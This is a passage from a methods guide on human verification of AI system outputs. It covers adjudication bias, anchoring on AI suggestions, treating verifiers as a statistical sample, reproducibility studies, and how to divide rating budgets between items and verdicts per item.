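Adjudication takes a lot of expert time, but a team may not need it for every item. Krause and colleagues used adjudicated grades for a tuning set equal in size to 0.22% of their training images, and reported that this substantially improved the algorithm.

### Adjudicating only the disagreements

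How a team selects items for adjudication can bias the result. Krause's specialists did not discuss images that all three had graded the same, so any lesion that all three missed stayed out of the reference labels. The problem is worse when the system under test helps select the items. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 sets of eye images, of which 17% had a single grader. Some of the single-grader studies adjudicated only the cases where the AI system and the grader disagreed. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, images that were not adjudicated likewise kept the grade on which the algorithm and a regional grader agreed.

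Adjudicating only the disagreements can push a system's score further from the truth, even if the adjudicator is perfect. In the earlier example, where the system shares seven in ten of the verifier's errors, it scores 94% although its true accuracy is 90%. The system and the verifier disagree on the other 6% of items, and the system is right on half of those. A perfect adjudicator gives the system credit for that 3%, which raises its score to 97%, while nobody rechecks the 7% of items on which both were wrong. The team should therefore also send the adjudicator a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed, without marking which ones they are.

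### What a reconciled label leaves out

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals analyse data with an AI agent. Two of the researchers independently rated how much each person had delegated, from level 1 (the agent works alone) to level 5 (full human involvement). They chose the same level for 10 of the 20 sessions and were one level apart on the other 10. They then settled every disagreement, and all reported results use the settled levels.

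Weighted kappa was 0.65, which the main text describes as substantial agreement, and an appendix gives the 50% figure. Someone who saw only the settled data would see 20 numbers that looked equally certain, although half of them had depended on which researcher was rating.

How much this matters depends on the finding. Ma and colleagues compared the settled levels with how involved participants said they usually are. The 12 participants with less expertise overstated their involvement by an average of 1.08 levels. Even if all ten disputed sessions were theirs and the settled level in each rose by one, the average gap would still be 0.25 levels. The eight experts understated their involvement by an average of 0.12 levels, or one level in total, so lowering a single expert's settled level by one would remove the gap.

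Ma and colleagues also treat levels 3 and above as "hands-on", so any session that one researcher placed at 2 and the other at 3 could have gone into either group. Repeating the analysis with each researcher's original ratings would show which findings depend on how the researchers settled their disagreements, but only if someone has kept those ratings.

### Verdicts given after an AI suggestion

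Some teams show verifiers an AI system's answer first, to save time and reduce disagreement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In the main part of the experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes applied. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's choices as text, as text labelled as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted. Five people judged each excerpt in each condition.

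Without suggestions, the annotators' majority vote included only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, it included 81 to 87%, depending on how they were presented, so telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident but took longer on average, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

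Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to score GPT-4. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds more of the right themes and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The frequency of themes also changed, with the unassisted majority applying "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts and the assisted majority applying it to 19.

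Some suggestions may have improved the labels, since the unassisted annotators had only low to moderate agreement and could have missed themes. But the assisted labels are not a fair test of GPT-4, because a wrong suggestion that annotators accept is counted as correct. A majority vote offers little protection against this when all five voters have seen the same suggestion. The shared suggestion also makes agreement among the annotators look better.

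Experts may resist suggestions more than these crowdworkers did. In a separate part of the study by Ma and colleagues, a language model drafted 160 scores for the participants' work, and two researchers with data-science expertise checked them. They changed 15, mostly because the model had missed a serious flaw in the analysis. Still, the weighted kappa of 0.88 between the drafts and the checked scores probably overstates how well the model would have matched experts scoring the work from scratch.

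### An order of work

A team should record independent verdicts before anyone discusses them or sees an AI suggestion, because it can't recover a first impression later. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports a study from Liberia in which two optometrists graded retinal images without seeing each other's grades, the AI system's results or the patient's history. A senior specialist then settled their disagreements. Verifiers who need to see an AI system's reasoning can record a verdict first and any change afterwards, as the reviewers did in the study by Rosset and colleagues.

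The next step, before aggregating the verdicts, is to fix avoidable causes of disagreement, such as verifiers' slips and gaps in the rubric. Otherwise a vote could turn a gap in the rubric into an official label, and Dawid and Skene's method could give less weight to the one verifier who noticed the gap. Sometimes the item itself lacks information. Tallam argues in the Hindustan Times that an AI system should ask for clarification when a user's question lacks essential context, so instead of voting on the system's guess, the team may need to judge whether it asked.

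The team should combine the remaining verdicts only if a decision requires a single label. Majority vote is reasonable when verifiers have similar skill and their errors are mostly independent. Dawid and Skene's method is more useful when skill varies and each person has judged many items. Adjudication is worth the extra effort when someone may have seen evidence that the others missed. If the disagreement is over standards, whoever is responsible for the standard should decide.

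Whichever method it uses, the team should keep the original verdicts and store the combined label beside them. If the institution later decides that every answer must include the deadline, the team can start by rechecking the answers that at least one verifier failed.

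## Verifiers as a sample: what human-subject research requires

A team that keeps its original verdicts can see how much its own verifiers differed, but readers usually want to know whether other verifiers would have reached the same result. If a company has two contractors rate its chatbot and announces that human reviewers gave it 7.2 out of 10, readers will take that as a claim about competent reviewers in general. If another company gave the same chatbot answers and instructions to two other competent people and got 5.9, that claim would be in doubt, even if none of the four had made a mistake.

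Such a claim has to hold for other verifiers too. The direct test is to repeat the study with new people, but this is expensive and rarely done. Using several verifiers from the start is a partial substitute, because the differences between them show roughly how much the average is likely to vary from one group to another. Research on human subjects uses the same method. A psychologist tests 40 students, rather than one student 40 times, because the differences among students are needed to estimate how uncertain a conclusion about people in general is.

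Statisticians call anything that varies across observations, such as the verifier or the item, a factor. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of human reasoning, describes a factor as random when its observed levels are a sample from a larger population to which the researcher wants to generalise. With a fixed factor, the claim covers only the levels in the study. A hospital's three pharmacists are a fixed factor if they check a system that only they will use, because nobody else's verdict matters. If a developer hires the same three to find out whether pharmacists would trust the system, they are a random factor, and the margin of error has to allow for the pharmacists the developer didn't hire.

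### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, named a version of this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose an experimenter tests whether people read nouns faster than verbs, using 40 people, 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The usual statistics of the time treated the people as a sample, but treated the 40 words as if there were no others. If several of the nouns happened to be short, the result could be significant and hold up with new participants, yet disappear with different words. Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explains that results from such an analysis extend to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

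The fallacy can produce many false findings. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments to see how often the standard tests would detect an effect that didn't exist. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the participants or only the words as a sample did so at least ten times as often as they should have. At the usual 5% threshold, that is at least half of all experiments with no real effect. Tests that allowed for both were too conservative in some conditions, and very conservative when the words differed little.

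Raaijmakers (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, credits Clark with a profound effect on how researchers on language and memory have analysed their data since. Other fields were slower to change. Nearly 40 years after Clark, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that researchers still seldom allowed for the sampling of stimuli. In one of their examples, researchers studying racial attitudes show participants photographs of a few Black and White people and draw conclusions about reactions to Black and White people in general.

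Classical analysis of variance could handle only one random factor at a time, so careful researchers ran one analysis for participants and another for items. Mixed models can treat both as samples at once. The 2025 tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons* presents this as their main advantage over simpler tests.

Tal Yarkoni applies the argument more broadly in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely model participants as a sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks and research sites, even though they clearly intend to generalise over those too. Their conclusions are therefore much broader than the hypotheses they tested statistically, and their false positive rate can be far higher than they think.

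AI evaluation is prone to the same fallacy, with the roles of people and items exchanged. Evaluators accept that their test questions are a sample, and calculate a margin of error from the number of questions. They are more likely to forget that the verifiers are a sample too. For instance, Ikeda and Ishikawa calculated a separate interval for each of their two coders, but these intervals accounted only for the sampling of pairs.

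### The variance of a mean score

The effect of a small sample of verifiers follows from the variance components. Suppose that every verifier scores every item once, and that each score is again the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a verifier effect and a residual. The team reports the average of all the scores. The overall mean is a constant, so it adds no uncertainty. The item effects average out over the number of items, nᵢ. Adding verifiers doesn't help with them, because a hard item is hard for everyone. The verifier effects average out only over the number of verifiers, nᵥ, since a severe verifier is severe on every item. The residual is different for each combination of verifier and item, so it averages out over all nᵥ × nᵢ scores. If the effects are independent, their variances add:

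variance of the mean = V(verifier) / nᵥ + V(item) / nᵢ + V(residual) / (nᵥ × nᵢ)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the team's average and the average it would get from unlimited verifiers and items. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, the variance components are 0.5 for verifiers, 2 for items and 3 for the residual.

| Design | Verifier part | Item part | Residual part | Standard error |
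|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 verifier, 100 items | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| 1 verifier, 1,000 items | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.71 |
| 5 verifiers, 100 items | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Using ten times as many items hardly improves the estimate, because with one verifier the standard error can never fall below √0.5, or about 0.71. Using five verifiers halves the standard error and takes half as many verdicts as the 1,000-item design.

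The team with one verifier is unlikely to notice the problem. It would calculate its standard error from the spread of the 100 scores and get √(5/100) = 0.22. That spread comes only from the items and the residual, because the verifier's severity is the same in every score. The usual 95% interval would extend 0.44 points either side of the average and would contain the true average across verifiers and items only about 45% of the time. With 1,000 items, the interval would shrink to 0.14 points either side and would contain the true average about 15% of the time.

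Differences between verifiers can dominate the error in a result even when they account for little of the variation in verdicts. In HealthBench, physicians account for 2.4% of that variation. The other 97.6% averages out over many verdicts, but one physician's severity affects the average however many cases that physician judges. If one such physician judged 1,000 cases and passed about half, the pass rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 from everything except the choice of physician. HealthBench's own averages are much less exposed to this error because they draw on 186 physicians.

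### Comparing two systems

When the same verifiers compare two systems, their general severity cancels out of the difference. Question difficulty also cancels, insofar as a question is equally hard for both systems. The system × verifier interaction does not cancel, so it stays in the variance of the difference:

2 × [V(system × verifier) / nᵥ + V(system × item) / nᵢ + V(residual) / (nᵥ × nᵢ)]

The 2 is there because each system has its own interactions and noise. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the expression in square brackets as the error variance for ranking systems.

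To continue the example, suppose the verifier variance splits into 0.4 for general severity and 0.1 for interaction with the system, and the item variance splits into 1.5 for general difficulty and 0.5 for interaction with the system. The residual variance stays at 3, and both systems answer the same 100 questions.

| Who judges | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| One verifier for each system | 1.03 |
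| One verifier for both systems | 0.52 |
| Five verifiers for each system, ten in all | 0.47 |
| The same five verifiers for both systems | 0.25 |

Using the same verifiers for both systems halves the error, so a team should nearly always do it, but one verifier is still not enough. Suppose verifiers on average would rate the two systems equally, and one verifier compares them on 100 questions. A test that allows only for the sampling of questions would give a significant result about 32% of the time, although its nominal rate is 5%. With 1,000 questions, the rate would be about 72%, because the larger study measures this verifier's preference more precisely and the test treats it as the preference of verifiers in general.

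### Readers and cases in radiology

Radiologists have a well-developed method for this problem. They often compare how well two kinds of scan show a disease, and the result is of little use if it holds only for the radiologists who took part. In a multi-reader multi-case study, each of several radiologists (the readers) typically interprets both kinds of scan for all the patients (the cases). Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe the most common designs and the program they wrote to plan them.

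Most such studies use a model that Obuchowski and Rockette proposed, or an earlier one that it includes as a special case. The analysis first reduces each reader's work with each method to a single measure of accuracy, usually the area under the curve, or AUC. It then treats that figure as a sum:

AUC = overall mean + method + reader + method × reader + error

The reader term allows some radiologists to be better than others with any scan. The method × reader term allows a radiologist to do unusually well with one kind of scan, and corresponds to the system × verifier interaction. The error comes largely from the choice of patients. The errors are correlated because every radiologist reads the same patients' scans. If the sample contains many easy cases, every AUC will tend to be high. The model represents these correlations with three covariances: Cov₁ for one reader using two methods, Cov₂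 for two readers using the same method, and Cov₃ for two readers using different methods.

From these assumptions, the variance of the difference between two methods, each averaged over r readers, works out as

(2 / r) × [V(method × reader) + V(error) − Cov₁ + (r − 1) × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

Adding patients reduces the error variance and the covariances but not the method × reader variance, so the variance cannot fall below 2V(method × reader) / r however many patients a study includes. Adding readers reduces every part of the variance except the part that comes from all the readers having seen the same patients. The readers' general skill doesn't appear because it cancels, as severity does.

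Hillis and Schartz apply this to a study of 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear in the wall of the aorta. Five radiologists looked for the tear on two kinds of MRI. The average AUC was 0.941 with one kind and 0.897 with the other, but the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. Hillis and Schartz then calculated how many readers and patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Six readers would need 170 patients and five would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough, presumably in part because three people give a poor estimate of how much readers vary.

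They repeated the calculation with the readers as a fixed factor, and the study needed considerably fewer patients, but its conclusion would then apply only to those particular readers. A study can also treat the readers as random and the cases as fixed, which gives a conclusion about radiologists in general reading those particular scans. Hillis and Schartz want authors to state which of these claims they are making and why, and complain that too many do not.

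The method is now common in studies of AI tools. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), for example, treats both readers and cases as random. Its readers gave each case a continuous score and a yes-or-no decision on recalling the patient. According to the study, US regulators explicitly endorse collecting both. The guidance is *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends how companies should test software that helps radiologists detect disease. It includes an appendix on sources of bias in reader studies that use existing images. The recommendations aren't binding, and the FDA accepts other approaches that satisfy the legal requirements.

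An evaluation of chatbots could use a similar design, with AI systems in place of scans. The main difference is that the ultrasound study had pathology results showing which lumps were malignant, so it could measure each reader's accuracy. Without such a reference, each verifier's average score for a system can replace the AUC. The analysis will then show whether other verifiers would probably give similar scores, but not whether the scores are right.

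### Repeatability and reproducibility

*QRA++* (Belz, 2025) takes two terms for repeated measurement from the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how closely measurements agree when the procedure, operators, instruments, conditions and place are the same and little time has passed. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when some of these change, and a good report states which. The team learns about repeatability if Anna and Ben judge the chatbot's answers again next week, and about reproducibility if two new people judge them.

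Belz measures both with a version of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the repeated results as a percentage of their mean. The ordinary coefficient tends to be too low when there are few results, and repeated evaluations usually provide only two to four. Belz therefore adds corrections and calls the result CV*. If a system scores 50 in one study and 60 in another, CV* is about 18. For human evaluations repeated on the same outputs under the same conditions, Belz regards values below about 12 as good.

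Belz compares a list of properties to decide whether two studies had the same conditions. The list includes the number of verifiers, their expertise and their training, but not who they were. Two studies with different verifiers can therefore count as having the same conditions, whereas the metrological definition of repeatability requires the same operators. Belz suggests that if the listed properties match and the results differ, there may be a reproducibility problem. But if each study had only two or three verifiers, the results may differ just because the studies used small samples of different people.

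### What happened when laboratories repeated evaluations

In the ReproHum project, many laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems as exactly as they can. *ReproHum: #0744-02* (Arvan and Parde, 2025) reports that the project examined 177 papers and found enough accessible information to repeat only about 13% of them.

Arvan and Parde's own repeat ranked the systems in the same order as the original study. In the original, people saw a question and two paraphrases of it, written by different systems, and chose the one that better kept the meaning. The study covered four systems and 200 questions, and three people judged each pair of paraphrases. For the repeat, Arvan and Parde recruited new people through a different website. On a scale from −100 to 100, the four systems scored 58, −6, −12 and −39 in the original and 57, 1, −13 and −45 in the repeat. The repeat collected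 3,600 verdicts. If it kept the original's batches of 32 pairs, there were more than 110 batches, so the average probably covers many different people.

Evaluations that relied on a couple of verifiers have had mixed results. In one, two people judged 300 definitions of scientific terms, 100 from each of three systems. Two laboratories repeated the fluency ratings, and Belz reports that both ranked the systems in the original order, although the scores differed (CV* was between 20 and 31). Two random rankings would both match the original with a probability of 1 in 36.

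Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0033-05*, repeated a different part of the same evaluation, in which verifiers decided whether each definition contained a factual error. They used the same 300 definitions and two new verifiers, both doctoral students in psychology.

| System | Flagged by both verifiers, original | Flagged by both verifiers, repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
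| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% | 112 |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 43 |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 21 |

In the original, the SVM reranker scored 51 points higher than DExperts on accuracy. An analysis that accounted only for the sampling of definitions would have given this gap a standard error of about 6 points, so it would have seemed beyond doubt. In the repeat, DExperts scored 3 points higher.

The new verifiers were more severe overall, but severity can't explain the change in ranking. Averaging the published shares of definitions flagged by both verifiers and by at least one gives the average rate at which a single verifier flagged definitions. This rate rose by about 40 points for the SVM reranker and 22 for GeDi, but fell by about 10 for DExperts. If the new pair had only been more severe, they would have flagged more definitions from every system, so this looks like a system × verifier interaction.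 It would have been hard to detect from agreement within each pair, which was 80% for the original verifiers and 76% for the new ones.

The original study's verifiers also included at least one of its authors, while Florescu and colleagues kept themselves out of the judging. They also had to rebuild the website. The new verifiers took about three hours, half the expected time, so they may have checked some facts too quickly. Two verifiers per study are too few to separate these explanations. Strikingly, though, the question was about factual errors, where one would expect a change of verifiers to matter less than it does for fluency.

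Belz reports that repeating a third evaluation, of systems that write about news headlines, reversed the ranking of three systems on overall quality but mostly preserved the ranking on social acceptability. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six.

Repeats can also contradict one another. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) collected three evaluations that two laboratories had each repeated, with three or four verifiers per study. In every case, one repeat closely matched the original and the other didn't. For example, three people ranked explanations of fact-checks by how well they covered the important points. The systems' scores correlated with the original scores at 1.00 in one repeat and at −0.54 in the other.

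Huidrom and Belz asked groups of language models to do the same judging. The models mostly agreed with the original evaluation and with the repeat that matched it, so Huidrom and Belz infer that the other repeat probably didn't reflect the true picture. They may well be right, since Arvan and Parde cite research that found coding errors and inaccurate reporting in repeated evaluations, and such a mistake could easily reverse a ranking. But the inference assumes that there is one true ranking. If verifiers really differ in what they value, the odd result may come from people with less common preferences, and the models' agreement may reflect a preference that they share. Repeating the evaluation with 30 people instead of three would help decide between these explanations.

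### The same papers before two committees

Peer review provides a larger test, with whole committees in place of single verifiers. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, programme chairs of the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, sent 166 of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 (26%). Since the conference accepted fewer than a quarter of papers, most of the agreement was about rejections. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

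The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with a tenth of a much larger set of submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the whole process again.

Each decision already combined the opinions of several reviewers and a more senior researcher, so aggregation had not made the result independent of who took part. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because a conference with limited places has to choose among many papers of similar quality, and small differences in opinion are enough to change whether a paper is accepted. A team that approves any answer above a fixed standard may see fewer reversals, but a team that picks the best of several similar chatbots faces much the same difficulty as the conference.

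### When there are only three verifiers

Treating three verifiers as a sample adds little rigour, because three people can't reliably represent a population. If verifiers' severities follow a normal distribution, the true variance between verifiers could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the value estimated from three people to 40 times that value. With the variance components used earlier, three verifiers and 100 items give a standard error of 0.44 on a ten-point scale. A 95% interval that allows for the uncertainty in the variance estimate would extend about 1.9 points either side of the average.

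Hillis and Schartz advise researchers to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if they want to generalise beyond them. With fewer, they recommend treating the readers as fixed. A team with three verifiers can do the same and report that these three people gave the chatbot an average of 7.2. The verifier term then drops out of the variance, and the standard error falls from 0.44 to 0.17. The standard error is smaller only because the claim is narrower, so the narrower claim has to appear wherever the result does. A summary that concludes "humans prefer system A" claims more than the statistics support, which is the problem Yarkoni describes.

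Hiring more people deals with only part of the objection. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticises the literature on sampling stimuli for implicitly assuming that any set of stimuli is random or representative. The same criticism applies to verifiers. Florescu and colleagues did not draw their two psychology students at random from everyone able to check a scientific definition, and recruiting 20 from the same faculty would not have changed that. A study with 20 would show fairly precisely how such students judge definitions. To extend the result to chemists, a researcher would need either a reason to think chemists judge the same way or a sample that included some.

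A study with three fixed verifiers can still be a sensible start. If all three prefer the same system by a wide margin, a larger study is worth funding to find out whether other people do too. If they disagree about which system is better, the team already knows that the result depends on who the verifiers are.

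## How many verifiers, and on how many items

A team that can pay for a larger study still has to choose between more items and more verdicts per item. With 1,000 verdicts, it could have one person judge each of 1,000 chatbot answers, ten people judge each of 100, or 100 people judge each of ten. Researchers call the number of items N and the number of verdicts on each item K, so the total number of verdicts is N × K. K is not the number of people in the study, because when K is 1, the 1,000 verdicts could come from one person or from 1,000.

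### What the team wants to measure

If the team only reports an average score, K should usually be 1. With the variance components used earlier for a ten-point scale (0.5 for verifiers, 2 for items and 3 for the residual) and a different person giving every verdict, the standard error is 0.07 for 1,000 answers with one verdict each, 0.15 for 100 answers with ten each, and 0.45 for ten answers with 100 each. The error grows because all three designs use 1,000 people, but those with fewer answers average out less of the variation between answers.

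Extra verdicts on each answer help more when the goal is a majority label for each answer, though the gain is often small. If 80% of people would pass an answer, a single verifier gives the majority verdict 80% of the time and a vote among five gives it 94% of the time, so adding more verifiers helps little. If only 55% would pass it, a vote among five gives the majority verdict 59% of the time, and a vote among 101 gives it only about 84% of the time.

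Some teams need to know how people split on each answer, for example to check whether an automated judge has low confidence on the same answers that divide people. Estimating the split takes many verdicts per answer. If 80% of people would pass an answer, the standard error of the estimated share is 18 percentage points with five verdicts, 13 with ten and 4 with 100.

### Simulated budgets

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the best split by simulation. The researchers work at Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, and the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. The simulation works roughly as follows:

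1. Fit a statistical model to real data in which several people labelled each item, and use it to generate K human verdicts on each of N items.
2. Generate K responses per item from each of two imaginary AI systems. System A follows the same distribution as the people, and system B does too, but with added errors.
3. Score both systems against the human verdicts and record the gap.
4. Repeat this many times, then do it again with the two systems' responses mixed together, which shows what gaps would appear if the systems were equally good.

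The p-value is the share of gaps from the mixed responses that exceed the gaps between A and B. Since B is worse by construction, a well-designed study should give a small p-value. Pandita and colleagues looked for the smallest budget that brought it down to 0.05.

They used five datasets. One contains judgements of toxic comments, one of unsafe chatbot conversations (DICES) and one of offensive text (D3code). The other two come from different questions about the same tweets about jobs. The table gives results for two ways of scoring a system. Accuracy is the share of items on which the system's most common response matches the most common human verdict. Total variation is the distance between the proportions of human verdicts and the proportions of system responses, so if 80% of people and 60% of the system's responses pass an item, it is 0.2.

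| Dataset | Budget for accuracy | Best K | Budget for total variation | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 verdicts can be enough if a team divides them well. The paper they summarize claims only that 1,000 verdicts were enough on each of the five datasets for at least one way of scoring. On two of the datasets, that number was not enough for accuracy.

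The best splits for total variation also contain very few items. Dividing each budget by K gives about eight comments for the toxicity data, six conversations for DICES and one tweet for the last row. So few items are enough in the simulation because the added errors make system B worse in much the same way on every item, which means almost any item will reveal the difference. Six questions would be too few for choosing between two real chatbots. One might be better on eligibility rules and the other on deadlines, so a small sample could easily make the worse one look better.

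The advice to use more than ten verdicts per item also assumes that the goal is a small p-value. At the same budgets, one to eight verdicts per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation. A team that wants to know how large the gap is might therefore collect fewer verdicts per item than a team that only wants to show that a gap exists.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran similar simulations with graded scores in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* and explained why the scoring method matters. If a study counts the items on which each system comes closer to the human average, small changes in a system's error often don't affect the count. If system A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins the item, and it still wins if a repeat puts its error at 0.11. Counting wins therefore benefits more from extra items. An average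 of the errors changes whenever any one of them changes, so it benefits more from steadier human averages.

Their budgets were much larger than 1,000. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 verdicts on each to detect a difference in average error. The two simulators define the difference between the systems differently, so the budgets aren't directly comparable. The advice about counting wins doesn't fully carry over either, since in *Forest vs Tree* the best K for wins was between 20 and 80 on three of the five datasets.

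### Rankings from professional translators

Evidence from real systems favours judging more items over collecting more verdicts per item when the goal is a ranking by average score. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in 15 sets of translations into German and 13 into Chinese, with three translators judging each translation. Riley and colleagues then sampled many smaller studies from these data and checked how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in another. For the same total number of verdicts, one verdict on each document consistently gave more stable rankings than two verdicts on each of half as many documents.

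This doesn't contradict the simulations that favoured a large K for total variation, because estimating an average takes different data from estimating a distribution. But all the smaller studies drew on the same 13 translators, so they can't show how stable the rankings would be with new translators. Riley and colleagues also warn that a stable ranking could still be biased.

How the work was assigned also mattered. The German rankings were roughly twice as stable when one translator judged every system's version of a document as when translations were assigned without restriction. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, though only the German data support this. The Chinese rankings were more stable when a few people did most of the judging.

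### Keeping track of people

The simulations by Homan and colleagues and those in *Forest vs Tree* generate each verdict as if a new person had given it. Real verifiers judge many items and bring the same habits to all of them, so Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) resampled people as well as items in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They compared three ways of building imaginary studies from real verdicts, all drawing with replacement, so the same person or item could appear more than once.

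One scheme draws a set of items and a set of people, then uses the same people's verdicts on every item. If the draw includes a severe person, that severity affects every item. The scheme requires data in which every person judged every item. DICES is a rare example, with 123 people who each judged the same 350 conversations.

Another scheme draws a new set of verifiers for every item. A severe verifier who judges one conversation probably won't judge the next, so severity mostly averages out, much as it does when every verdict comes from a new person.

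The remaining scheme follows the batches in which crowdworkers often receive their work. In the toxicity data, the same people judged all 20 comments in a batch. The scheme draws batches, then comments within each batch, then people who judged that batch, and it uses those same people for every comment drawn from the batch.

On DICES, with 5,000 verdicts from 40 people on each of 125 conversations, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the same people judged every conversation and 0.019 when new people judged each one. A team using a threshold of 0.05 would reach the same conclusion either way, but ignoring who gave each verdict would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

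These results come from simulations that randomly altered 30% of system B's responses. Whether new people judged each conversation or the same people stayed throughout mattered more when the systems were closer. With 20% altered, 25,000 verdicts were enough if new people judged each conversation, but no budget up to 50,000 verdicts was enough if the same people stayed.

On the toxicity data, accounting for the batches raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 verdicts to 2,500, with one verdict per comment in both cases. In batches of 20, 2,500 verdicts involve only 125 draws of a person, whereas 500 verdicts without batches involve 500. Pandita and colleagues tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

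The follow-up also weakens the rule that majority labels need only one or two verdicts. For accuracy, the best K was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code, compared with 1 and 2 in *Forest vs Tree*. Close splits may partly explain this, since a few votes often fail to find the majority. The best K on the toxicity data was still 1, but only five people had judged each comment, so a larger K mostly repeats the same verdicts. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five people, its p-values behaved much like those for toxicity. The low K may therefore be due to how few people judged each comment rather than anything about toxicity.

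### How far the simulations apply

Each simulated system gives K responses to every item, as a crowd would. In the follow-up, those responses are resampled human verdicts, so a "system" can reflect a severe person's habits. This probably accounts for some of the extra uncertainty that comes from tracking which person gave each verdict, and a real AI system wouldn't contribute it in the same way.

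The set-up best fits a test of an automated judge against human labels, and fits less well when people score a chatbot's own answers. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting the method to that case by simulating the scores that each chatbot receives, but they didn't test this in their experiments.

A budget that just reaches p = 0.05 is also risky to adopt. The p-value summarises many simulated studies, and individual studies vary. If the gaps are normally distributed with equal spread, between a quarter and a half of studies of that size would miss the difference, depending on how the calculation compares the two sets of gaps.

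Most of the data concern toxicity, safety and offence, where people often disagree, so the advice to collect many verdicts may not apply to checkable facts. Pandita and colleagues also say they haven't tested their recommended splits by collecting new verdicts, because this would have exceeded their budget.

### When each verdict takes an expert an hour

1,000 verdicts is a modest number for crowdworkers who label short comments. If each verdict takes a physician an hour, 1,000 verdicts take about half a year of full-time work and, at ten verdicts per item, cover only 100 items.

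Suppose that a team comparing two systems can afford 120 hours, enough for 60 verdicts on each system. Whoever judges a question judges both systems' answers to it. The earlier example had variances of 0.1 for system × verifier, 0.5 for system × item and 3 for the residual. With these values, the standard error of the difference between the systems is:

| Plan | Verdicts per answer | Standard error |
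|---|---|---|
| One expert judges 60 questions | 1 | 0.56 |
| Five experts judge the same 12 questions | 5 | 0.47 |
| Five experts judge 12 different questions each | 1 | 0.40 |
| Ten experts judge 6 different questions each | 1 | 0.37 |

Spreading the work over more experts and more questions gives the best result, but new experts take time to train. If each needs four hours of training from the same budget, the standard error is 0.42 with five experts and 0.44 with ten, so hiring the second five no longer helps. In medicine, much of an expert's time may go into reading the case. An expert who has already read it can judge the second system's answer more quickly, which is another reason to give both systems' answers to the same expert.

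To see where its experts disagree, the team could instead have all ten experts judge the same two questions and give each expert four others. The standard error would rise from 0.37 to about 0.43, but the team would have ten verdicts on each of four answers and could read the reasons for any disagreement.

### Using a pilot to choose the numbers

These calculations require the variance components, which the team usually doesn't know before the study. In generalizability theory, a G-study therefore estimates the components first, and a D-study then uses them to work out how many items and verifiers a planned evaluation needs. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a target generalizability coefficient of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of the variance in the systems' average scores reflects real differences between the systems.

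Suppose a pilot produces the same three values and also puts the variance between systems at 0.5. If every verifier judges every question, the team would need:

| Verifiers | Questions | Verdicts per system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough | – |
| 2 | 360 | 720 |
| 3 | 68 | 204 |
| 5 | 31 | 155 |
| 10 | 18 | 180 |

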